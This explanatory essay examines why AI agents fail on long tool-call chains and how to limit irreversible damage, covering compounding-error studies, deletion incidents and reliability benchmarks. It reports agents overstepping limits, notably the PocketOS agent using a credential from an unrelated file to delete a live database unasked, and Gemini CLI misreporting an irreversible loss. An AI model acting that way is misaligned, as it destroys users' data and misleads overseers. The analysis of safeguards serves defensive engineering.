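*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a chain in which every call matters. In the test, gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open model, computes MD5, a standard method for turning a text into a short code. This takes 196 tool calls in 64 rounds. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to copy four large numbers from each round to the next. If it copies one wrongly, every later result is wrong. The model can't guess the final code, so a correct one shows that the whole chain was correct.

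At 99% accuracy per call, the product rule predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs (62%) that produced a code were correct. Pai and Xian take this as evidence that the difficulty of long tasks isn't fundamental.

But the 62% figure is too high because it excludes 71 runs that never produced a code. If they count as failures, the success rate is 20% (21 of 105). That is probably too low, since some of the excluded runs were development runs that the researchers had aborted. With a second provider, no run succeeded. Two gave a wrong code and another 71 gave none.

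Both figures are consistent with errors compounding according to the product rule. A success rate of 62% over 196 calls corresponds to an accuracy of 99.75% per call, and 20% corresponds to 99.2%. The experiment shows that a model can be accurate enough for a chain of this length, at least when the tools are exact and it is completely clear how to use them.

The failures fit a constant error rate less well. Nearly half of the 71 runs without a code at the first provider stopped within 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which independent slips would almost never produce. The harness also made a large difference. When it removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls.

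Keeping a written record may prevent some of these slips. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the model in the MD5 experiment had to track the round number without writing it down and sometimes lost count. In the paper's own tests, the model wrote down a counter and read it back at every step, and the count stayed correct. Adding one to a counter is easy, but a support agent could also write down the customer, the charge and the unit of the amount, and check each call against that note.

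The product rule therefore works best as a point of comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" and not an empirically confirmed law. It cites Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business for a long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. A single average accuracy can't describe an agent that usually does well but occasionally fails completely.

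### The half-life model

A related idea measures tasks by time instead of steps. METR's tests relate an agent's success to how long each task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule explained these results well: the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life $T$, and it completes a task of length $t$ with probability

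$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks of about 39 minutes, and to succeed 99% of the time, to tasks of less than two minutes.

Ord gave up this hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis of the data in which every model's chance of failing per minute fell as tasks got longer. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts and worse on short ones. Ord added that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is unknown, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

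In November 2026 Zhao showed that such data can't establish a decline within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half, and these rates never change. On average it fails 5.5% of first steps. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and most of the remaining tasks are easy, so the average failure rate is only about 2.2%, even though the rate within each task is constant. The agent also completes 47% of 20-step tasks, whereas a uniform failure rate of 5.5% would give 32%. Differences in difficulty thus also help explain why agents in APIFlow-Bench complete more tasks than the product rule predicts.

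Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the chance of failing stays constant during a task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task about as often as in one run of a similar 60-minute task. If the chance falls as the agent goes on, the single long run should succeed more often. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a decline for any model. For the five strongest models in the first of two data releases, the results suggested that the chance of failing rises during a task.

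Zhao's conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that an hour-long task behaves like a longer version of a half-hour task. In the second release, the result for the strongest models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The half-life is still a rough summary of how success falls with task length, but it is still unknown whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a particular task. The results also can't be converted into a figure for tool calls, since a minute of human work may take an agent one call or twenty.

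### What would show that opacity compounds

None of these studies varied how well the agent understood its tools. Hallinan and colleagues claim that opacity compounds when an agent depends on several opaque tools. This is plausible, but their main experiments don't isolate the number of tools, because the versions of their chess and search tests differ in both the number of tools and what the tools do.

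A better experiment would keep the tasks fixed and change only the tool descriptions. Each task might need 20 calls, eight of them to tools whose descriptions omit a fact, such as a unit or a date format. Those eight calls would all go to the same tool in one version and to eight different tools in another. The table shows the predictions of two simple models, assuming the agent gets a missing fact right 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes.

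| Calls to opaque tools | Agent guesses afresh at each call | Agent guesses once per tool and keeps to it |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, eight calls | 17% | 80% |
| Two tools, four calls each | 17% | 64% |
| Eight tools, one call each | 17% | 17% |

If an agent's success depended on how many poorly documented tools it used rather than how many calls it made, the failures would come from persistent misunderstandings of those tools, and correcting one description would fix many calls. Running the same tasks with complete descriptions would show how often the agent fails for other reasons.

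Each task would need several runs per model to show whether an agent repeats the same wrong guess or makes a new one each time. Half of the tools could return an error after a wrong guess, and the other half could accept the guess silently. An agent can learn from errors, so mistakes caused by an opaque interface should compound less with tools that return them. In some runs, the researchers could also correct the first wrong value and let the agent continue. If the rest of the run then succeeded, the later failures in uncorrected runs had come from that value. If the agent made the same mistake at the next call, it was still relying on the same wrong assumption about the tool.

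## Mistakes that cannot be undone

If an agent refunds 25 cents instead of $25, the mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices. Deleting a shop's only copy of its orders could do much more damage, even if it happened far less often. The risk from a wrong call depends on how likely it is, what the agent has permission to change, and whether anyone can reverse the change in time.

Suppose an agent makes a certain wrong call with probability $p$. With probability $r$ somebody reverses it in time, which costs $C_u$ including the disruption in the meantime. Otherwise the loss is $C_l$. The expected harm per task is then

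$$p\,\big[r\,C_u + (1-r)\,C_l\big]$$

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database in one of 10,000 clean-up jobs, losing $1 million each time. If nobody can undo the deletion, the expected harm is $100 per job. If the owner undoes 95% of such deletions at a cost of $1,000 each, the expected harm falls to about $5. Without an undo function, the model would have to make this mistake about 20 times less often to achieve the same result. If the agent cannot delete the database, this risk disappears, however poor the model's judgement. These numbers are invented, but real incidents have depended on the same factors.

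### Files that Gemini CLI apparently didn't delete

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, tried out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in a command window. Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The conversation, as Gupta reported it, went like this:

1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in.
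2. It ran a command to create the new folder one level up, and took this to have worked.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` stands for every file and `..` for the folder one level up.
4. It couldn't find the files afterwards. It told Gupta that the command to create the folder had probably failed and that the data were lost.

According to an explanation Gupta published, written with the help of AI, Windows treated each move as a rename because the folder didn't exist. Each file would then have taken the same new name and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this account and describes the files as permanently deleted.

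But on Windows, neither `move` nor the newer `Move-Item` would overwrite one file after another. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, two commenters pointed out that `move` stops with an error if someone tries to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist. According to Microsoft's manual page *Move-Item*, the newer command instead renames the first file and then reports that the name is taken.

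A later comment in the Hacker News discussion quotes a message in which Gupta reported finding the files in the top folder of the C: drive and said the responses from Gemini and Claude had been misleading. How they got there isn't established. One commenter had guessed that the agent's commands ran from a different folder than the one they were written for, so `..` pointed to an unexpected place. That would fit where Gupta found the files.

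If so, the agent misunderstood its tool and then raised a false alarm about the consequences. It could move files out of the project folder, but it told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching there, so it could not check the result. When it confessed to an "unacceptable, irreversible failure," it was wrong that the failure was irreversible, but people believed it. As of June 2026, the AI Incident Database entry had no correction.

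### PocketOS and the deleted volume

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, did happen. The founder published Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company, which responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events of Friday, 24 April 2026:

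1. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding program, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway.
3. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account.
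4. The agent sent Railway's programming interface a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier.
5. The interface deleted the volume at once. It held the live database, and the backups disappeared from view along with it.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers were standing at the counters of rental businesses that had no record of them.

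The post that made the incident famous was written at this stage, so it describes the last three months of data as gone. Railway then recovered the database, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms the recovery. The deletion was reversible, but nobody at PocketOS could have known this on Saturday, and the recovery came too late for that day's rentals.

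The two companies disagree about the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. It is unclear from the post which copy Railway used for the recovery. A backup that customers can't find or restore without the provider's help is of limited use to them in an emergency.

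They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers and can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, and that project tokens can be limited to one environment, but admits that the setup page didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right, because these narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but none of them, as Railway describes them, limits it to one kind of action, such as managing web addresses. Only the system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf offers finer permissions.

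### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also listed the safety rules it had broken.

Anyone with the session record could check whether the agent opened the documentation. The request, which appears in both companies' posts, contained an identifier but did not mention an environment. But nobody can confirm from a log that the agent believed the deletion would stay within staging. A model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and Gemini CLI's explanation seems to have been false.

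The confession may be too harsh. One rule quoted in it prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume violates the spirit of that rule, but the rule as quoted doesn't mention it. A rule against deletions of any kind would have been clearer, though the agent might have ignored that too.

### A home directory deleted by mistake

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a statement published by the developer Simon Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI mentions "a handful of reports" and describes the usual pattern. The user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (software that limits which files a program can change) or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder, then deleted the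 real home folder by mistake.

`HOME` is a setting that programs read to find the user's personal files. Pointing it at an empty folder is a common way to test a program without touching those files. The statement doesn't give the exact commands, but the mistake could happen like this:

1. The agent sets `HOME` to a temporary folder and runs a test there.
2. The harness starts the next command in a fresh shell, where `HOME` has its original value again.
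3. To clean up, the agent deletes the folder that `HOME` refers to, and with it the user's documents.

The last command would be harmless if the new value still applied. An agent can't tell from the command's text which folder it will delete, so it has to know how the harness handles settings between commands, print the folder's full path first, or use the temporary folder's path directly.

Users have reported other deletions that OpenAI's statement doesn't cover. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they asked Codex to move a cache and lost 700 GB of other files from the same drive. Another says Codex deletes files permanently instead of sending them to the recycle bin. Nobody has verified these reports.

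An agent can also be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases from security tests. The instructions told the models that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People gave the false instruction, but a model that saw evidence against it could have stopped to ask.

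### Four explanations for one loss

People have blamed the PocketOS deletion on the model's judgement, an unclear interface, excessive permission and the missing backup. One way to compare these explanations is to consider what would have happened if only one of these factors had been different.

| Single change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the credential problem and asks what to do | No deletion |
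| The interface's response warns that the volume holds live data and asks for confirmation | Uncertain, since the agent could have confirmed it |
| Every token within the agent's reach covers only staging | Railway refuses the request, if the volume belonged to the live system |
| The interface waits 48 hours before deleting | Crane cancels the deletion the same afternoon |
| PocketOS has a recent backup with another provider | Hours of disruption and little lost data |

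Several of these changes would have been enough on their own, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause. A bad tool description might explain why the agent expected the deletion to stay within staging, but not why it took a credential from an unrelated file to do something nobody had requested. That was poor judgement, and a better description of `volumeDelete` might not have changed it.

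Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, however, while its programming interface deleted them immediately. A person or agent who knew about the dashboard's delay could reasonably have expected the programming interface to have one too.

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. Stronger models have appeared since and may make such mistakes less often, but a model's judgement varies from run to run, and instructions in a prompt can't block an action. The owner can set up permissions and recovery in advance, and they work the same way however the model behaves. They are also what the incidents most clearly have in common. The Codex deletions mostly required full access without a sandbox, and the PocketOS deletion required a token for the whole account.

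These incidents don't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has published the number of failures or the number of tasks in which a similar failure could have happened. The known cases are also a biased sample, since people share dramatic failures and seldom mention a deleted file they quickly restored. Some reports are false, as the Gemini case probably was. For the same reasons, the cases can't show whether agents do more damage than human engineers, who also delete live databases.

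### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most direct control is a token that allows only what the task requires. The support agent's token, for example, could allow refunds up to $100 but not the deletion of customers. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what each task needs, create the token and renew it, and the agent will fail when it needs a permission nobody thought of. Developers tired of such failures tend to create one token that works everywhere.

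A narrow token also offers little protection if a broader one is in a nearby file. Railway recommends its MCP server, where users log in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can access, and keep no tokens on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool. It can also bypass the server if it finds an old token elsewhere, which is essentially what happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent can't "go rogue" on the server because the set of tools is fixed. A sandbox that hides other folders would keep the agent from finding old tokens in them, but a coding agent may need some of the hidden files.

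Blocking particular commands is easier than restricting which files any command can change, but less reliable. One user in the Hacker News discussion prevents Claude Code from running `rm`, the usual command for deleting files on Linux and macOS. That block would not have stopped Gemini CLI, which used `move`, or one of the reported Codex deletions, which used the Windows command `rd`. An agent can also write a short program that deletes files without any of these commands.

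### Previews and delayed deletion

A preview shows what a call would do before the tool changes anything. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and applies them only when the user confirms. A preview of the PocketOS request could have read "deletes the live database and hides its backups". A preview is useful only if it comes from the tool's own data, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistake and might have read "deletes the staging volume".

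Tool makers have to build a preview for each action, which is hard when its effects depend on other companies' systems. The situation can also change between the preview and the call. An agent working unattended may approve its own preview, so another reader has to check the preview, or a rule has to block certain changes automatically.

Delayed deletion works even if nobody spots the mistake in advance. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that deletions through the company's interface now take effect only after 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of tokens. The founder of PocketOS noticed the loss within minutes, so the delay would have let the company undo the deletion with little disruption.

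The delay has confused some users. In August 2026, one complained on Railway's forum that every way of deleting a volume reported success but the volume was still there (*Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026)). The company's support bot explained that the deletion was already scheduled and that nobody could speed it up. Another user reported the same problem in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Both users checked whether the deletion had worked, as a careful agent should, but the check misled them.

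An agent in that position might keep deleting, or try a more drastic method. The first user was worried enough to warn the staff not to touch the live volume in the same project. Railway could avoid much of this by returning "scheduled for deletion" and a date instead of only reporting success. It emails the owner a link to cancel the deletion, which also alerts a person if an agent has made a mistake.

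A delay has other drawbacks. The owner may need the storage space, or may have a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. A delay also protects only against mistakes that someone notices before it ends. If an agent deletes records that the finance department opens once a month, 48 hours will probably be too short. Some actions, such as a payment due today, can't be delayed.

### Why approval can fail

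Crane proposes that destructive actions require a confirmation the agent can't give itself, for instance by text message or email. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the message had gone to someone who understood the request. But the request contained only `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning with `3d2c42fb`, and a reviewer who also read the agent's explanation that it was repairing staging might well have approved it.

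An approval step helps most when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its calls wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so that 0.5% of calls go through wrong. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misleading tool description that the reviewer also relies on. The reviewer still catches 90% of the other half but none of these, and the share of wrong calls that go through is

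$$5\% \times (0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1) = 2.75\%$$

This is more than five times as high. A second reviewer or a second model with the same description would hardly improve it.

The confirmation should state the consequences in terms the reviewer can judge, such as "The customer will receive $0.25" or "This volume is in use by the live booking system". Asking the reviewer to type the volume's name forces a pause but is weaker, because a name like "postgres-volume" (Postgres is a common database) doesn't show whether the data are live.

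Approval also takes time, and people who confirm dozens of harmless actions a day will soon stop reading them. One developer in the Hacker News discussion reviews every command while running two or three agents at once and still reports a large productivity gain. This requires someone at the screen who understands the commands, so it doesn't work for an agent running overnight. A company can reduce the burden by requiring approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, but if a tool is poorly documented, the company may not be able to tell which actions those are.

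### Checks before and after a call

Software can also enforce conditions on each call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, use an idea from the 1960s called Hoare logic, in which a programmer states what must be true before an operation and what must be true after it. Their system works in five steps:

1. It keeps a record of trusted facts, separate from the conversation. Each has a name, a value and a type.
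2. Every tool has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. When the model asks for a tool, the system finds suitable candidates and ranks them.
3. It removes the candidates whose preconditions the trusted facts don't satisfy. If three tools have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the first fails its precondition, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.
4. It runs the chosen tool and checks the result against the postcondition, for instance whether a value has the right format and lies in a plausible range.
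5. If the result passes, the system adds it to the trusted facts. If not, it discards the result and leaves the facts as they were.

A precondition for deleting a volume could require a trusted fact that the volume belongs to staging. An agent that had only guessed this would have to look it up first.

The researchers tested ToolGate on ToolBench and on three groups of MCP-Universe tasks. These are the success rates on the latter for GPT-5.2, the stronger of OpenAI's models at the time and since superseded:

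| Method | Maps and navigation | Code repositories | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent loop (ReAct) | 18.9% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| Best competing method (ToolChain*) | 30.0% | 39.4% | 85.0% |
| ToolGate | 35.5% | 45.5% | 90.0% |

The improvement over an ordinary agent is large, but the lead over the best competing method is only two tasks each in code repositories and finance. More importantly for irreversible mistakes, the scores measure completed tasks and don't show how many harmful calls the checks prevented.

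A precondition can stop a call, but a postcondition applies only after the tool has run. Discarding the result at that point keeps a wrong stock price out of later steps, but it doesn't bring back a deleted volume. The system's record would also still list the volume as existing. When a write fails its postcondition, the harness should instead mark the outcome as unknown and check the real state.

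The contracts can be wrong as well. Liu and colleagues took their information about the tools from official documentation, so if the documentation for the refund tool left out the unit, the contract would too. The checks also apply only to calls that pass through the system, and at PocketOS the agent sent its request straight to Railway.

### Undoing a chain of calls

When a mistake affects several systems, undoing one call isn't enough. Databases solve this with transactions, which ensure that either all the changes in a group take effect or none does. A payment company, an email service and a ticket system don't share a database, so an agent can't group its actions this way. Since the 1980s, engineers have used a substitute called a saga. Each step comes with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

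*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to teams of agents. It keeps a record, outside the models' context, of each step and what depends on it, and uses separate checks to validate the plans. *Atomix* (2026) also distinguishes effects that can be delayed from those that can't. It holds back the first kind until they are safe to commit, and tracks the second so that it can compensate for them if the task fails.

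After the refund to the wrong Anna Meyer, a saga could easily reopen the ticket. It could send a second email, but it couldn't undo the first. It could recover the $25 only if the customer agreed to have the card charged again. An agent should therefore do the reversible steps first and leave the payment until it has confirmed the customer's identity. With Atomix's approach, the harness could also hold the email until the refund had passed its checks.

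Somebody has to write and test a compensating action for every tool, and each one is itself a tool call that can fail. If five compensating actions each work 95% of the time, all five work only about 77% of the time. Repeating a failed action is also risky unless it has an idempotency key. Other people may have acted in the meantime, for instance by shipping a replacement because the ticket was closed. A saga also starts undoing steps only when it detects a failure. The PocketOS deletion reported no error, so it wouldn't have triggered the compensating actions, and neither would a quiet failure such as the 25-cent refund.

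Mistakes are easiest to undo when something saves the earlier state automatically. A developer in the Hacker News discussion says Claude deleted a whole source file while removing one unused function, detected the mistake and ran an undo command. It was the wrong command, but it worked because the developer had told Claude to save a version after every command. Other commenters warned that an agent can also delete the folder that holds the saved versions. One of them uses a separate program to copy everything elsewhere at regular intervals.

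## Testing reliability before and after deployment

A shop that wants its agent to make refunds unsupervised needs to know how often the agent will get one wrong. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run with working tools. An agent with a high score may still fail when a customer words the request differently or the payment service responds slowly. A polite refusal and a payment to the wrong customer also count the same in this score.

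### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let $p_t$ be the probability that an agent completes task $t$ in one run. For $T$ tasks, the average success rate and the rate of succeeding in all of $k$ independent runs are

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Some benchmarks report pass@$k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs. This metric suits a programmer who can discard four bad drafts and keep the fifth, but it doesn't suit a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't discard the bad ones.

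*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026; not the Gemini CLI user of the same surname) extends the second measure to include test conditions. Its function $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$ gives the share of tasks that an agent completes in all $k$ runs when a program rewords the requests to a degree $\varepsilon$ and makes tools fail with intensity $\lambda$.

In a hypothetical example, Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always completes the same 80% of the tasks and never completes the others. Tool faults then reduce each agent's chance of success on every task by a tenth.

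| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Success in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Average success with faults | 72% | 72% |
| Success in all five runs with faults | 19% | 47% |

On an ordinary day, both agents would get the same number of refunds wrong. Agent A could fail on any task, but the shop can use a few test runs to find out which tasks agent B can't do and send those to a person.

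You can't calculate the third row from the first. Raising 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, which is right for agent A but far too low for agent B. The gap can also be large in practice. Gupta cites τ-bench results in which agents averaged 60% but reached only 25% when several runs of a task all had to succeed.

### Fifteen models over two years

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability, grouped into four dimensions, based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. The study first appeared in February 2026, and the current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026.

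Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks that had known errors.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same across runs | Outcomes varied in all models, and newer ones were not reliably better |
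| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models did well with faults and formats, but rewording still caused failures |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

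Average reliability across the first three dimensions rose only a little over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved faster. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this average because a good average can hide rare disasters.

The measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

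where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, agent A in the example would score 0.36 and agent B would score 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate next to it.

The overall score depends on choices an operator may not share. Consistency makes up a third of it and includes whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses about the same amount of computation each time. A support agent that sometimes looks up the customer first and sometimes the order first loses points even if every refund is correct. The slow rise in the overall score is therefore weaker evidence about results than it seems. The low outcome consistency is more worrying, though GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7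 and the other models in the study all now have stronger successors.

### Faults that a test can miss

To test robustness to faults, Rabanser and colleagues had a program interfere with 20% of tool calls. It picked the kind of fault at random in these proportions:

| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Partial data | 5% |
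| Unreadable response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

The first four make up 90% of the faults, and each comes with an explicit error. An agent could accept every partial or empty result as complete and still handle 93% of these faults correctly, as long as it handled every error and unreadable response well. Such an agent is quite plausible, since Kraishan's agents noticed far fewer wrong values than error messages.

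The agents may also have met fewer faults than the 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. The share of calls in which a fault reaches the agent is then

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

If an agent makes ten calls per airline task, one pass through all 26 tasks would include about five faults, of which on average only 0.4 would be partial or empty results. If the agent itself does the retrying, as it does according to the accompanying text, the same pass would include 52 faults, three or four of them partial or empty results. Either way, a score near the maximum is weak evidence that the agent handles quiet failures well.

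This procedure can't produce an ambiguous write. When the program returns a timeout, it hasn't run the tool, so a retry is always safe. Gupta's fault program treats timeouts the same way. An agent that blindly repeats every failed refund could do well in both tests and then pay real customers twice.

The faults in ReliabilityBench are better balanced. At the setting used in the experiments, half of them alter the content of a response by cutting it short, changing its format or returning old data. When partial responses were the only fault, agents succeeded in 78 of 80 runs, compared with 79 for timeouts and 75 for rate limits. A difference of a few runs is not enough to establish Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. The grading checks only the final state of the simulated system, so a run counts as a success even if the agent books the right flight but tells the customer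 the wrong price.

A test should report a separate score for each kind of fault, because a single average depends largely on the proportion of each kind that the tester chose to include.

### What a benchmark holds fixed

Other benchmarks control different parts of the test. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses simulated tools whose faults occur at the same points each time. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) stores every tool response in a file, so the tools can't malfunction. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses real MCP servers.

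| Benchmark | Held fixed | Varied | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | The end state that counts as success | Repetition, wording and faults | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o |
| ToolMisuseBench | The tools, the timing of faults, and the limits on calls and retries | The agent | Three rule-based programs |
| AgentCE-Bench | Every tool response | The length of the task and the number of misleading options | 13 open models |
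| MCP-Atlas | The request, the available tools and the limit on calls | The agent, though real servers can also change | 20 models in the original paper |

ReliabilityBench tests whether an agent reaches the same end state however the customer words the request. Rewording lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success from 96.9% to 88.1%, and rewording combined with faults lowered it to 84.0%. Gupta writes that average success overstates reliability by 20% to 40%, but none of the reported drops is that large. The experiment ran each task only twice, so it could not show how success falls over many repetitions.

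Exact replay, as in ToolMisuseBench, helps developers test whether a change to an agent helped. If a developer changes only the retry rule, any difference in the result comes from that change or from the model's randomness. The published results cover only three simple programs and no language models. Each program completed 25% of the tasks, but none completed any with a rate limit or a refused authorization, so the results don't show whether those tasks can be solved.

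The results show that better recovery does not always lead to more completed tasks. A program that repaired malformed calls recovered from half of the timeouts and a simpler one recovered from none, yet their success rates on those tasks were almost the same, at 50.2% and 49.9%. Sigdel and Baral also count how many tasks an agent completes within a given number of calls, so that an agent can't score well by retrying endlessly. In these tests, success was 25% whether the programs had 4 calls or 32.

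AgentCE-Bench is useful as a control because its tools never fail, so differences in score come from the models and not from outages. The agent fills gaps in a timetable or similar plan, and some of the options fit a gap but break a rule that covers the whole plan. Scores ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. An operator can set up a similar control by running an agent first with saved tool responses and then with faults. If the agent fails with saved responses, a better retry rule won't fix those failures.

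### Scores on real servers

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real servers with 220 tools. The task requests never name a tool, so the agent has to find the ones it needs among similar tools that don't help. Real servers have their own delays, limits and error messages, which a simulator's author might not think of.

Bandi and colleagues reported a best score of 82.2%. On the leaderboard that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, maintains, the top scores in late 2026 were:

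| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |

The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order is uncertain. The list did not yet include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the newest Claude models.

A shop can't treat the 88% pass rate as the share of refunds an agent would handle correctly. A language model grades the final answer against a list of facts, and the task passes if the answer earns at least 75% of the points. An answer with three correct facts and one error passes. Because the grader reads only the answer, an agent that made an unwanted change to a database and then gave the right answer would also pass.

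The harness also affects scores. In April 2026 Scale AI began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, replaced the grading model and raised the limit on calls. Claude Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, up from 62.3% under the old method, though some of the difference may come from the model's settings. If a company's own harness doesn't retry calls, its agent will have to deal with errors that retries now hide in the benchmark.

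Bandi and colleagues attribute 63.3% of the diagnosed failures to how agents understood the task or used the results, and 36.7% to the tool calls themselves. An older analysis on Scale AI's page attributes roughly half to two-thirds of each model's failures to tool use. The models and categories differ, so the figures don't show a trend. Neither analysis separates agents that ignored a good tool description from agents that never had one.

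### An estimate for an operator

An operator can combine its own traffic with a measured failure rate. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 writes a day, and the outcome of 1 in 1,000 is unknown to the agent. In the LIMBO experiment, 28% of runs with a fault produced a duplicate with the original tools, and 4% did once every write accepted an idempotency key. That gives

$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.28 = 28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.04 = 4$$

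duplicates a day, or about 10,000 and 1,500 a year.

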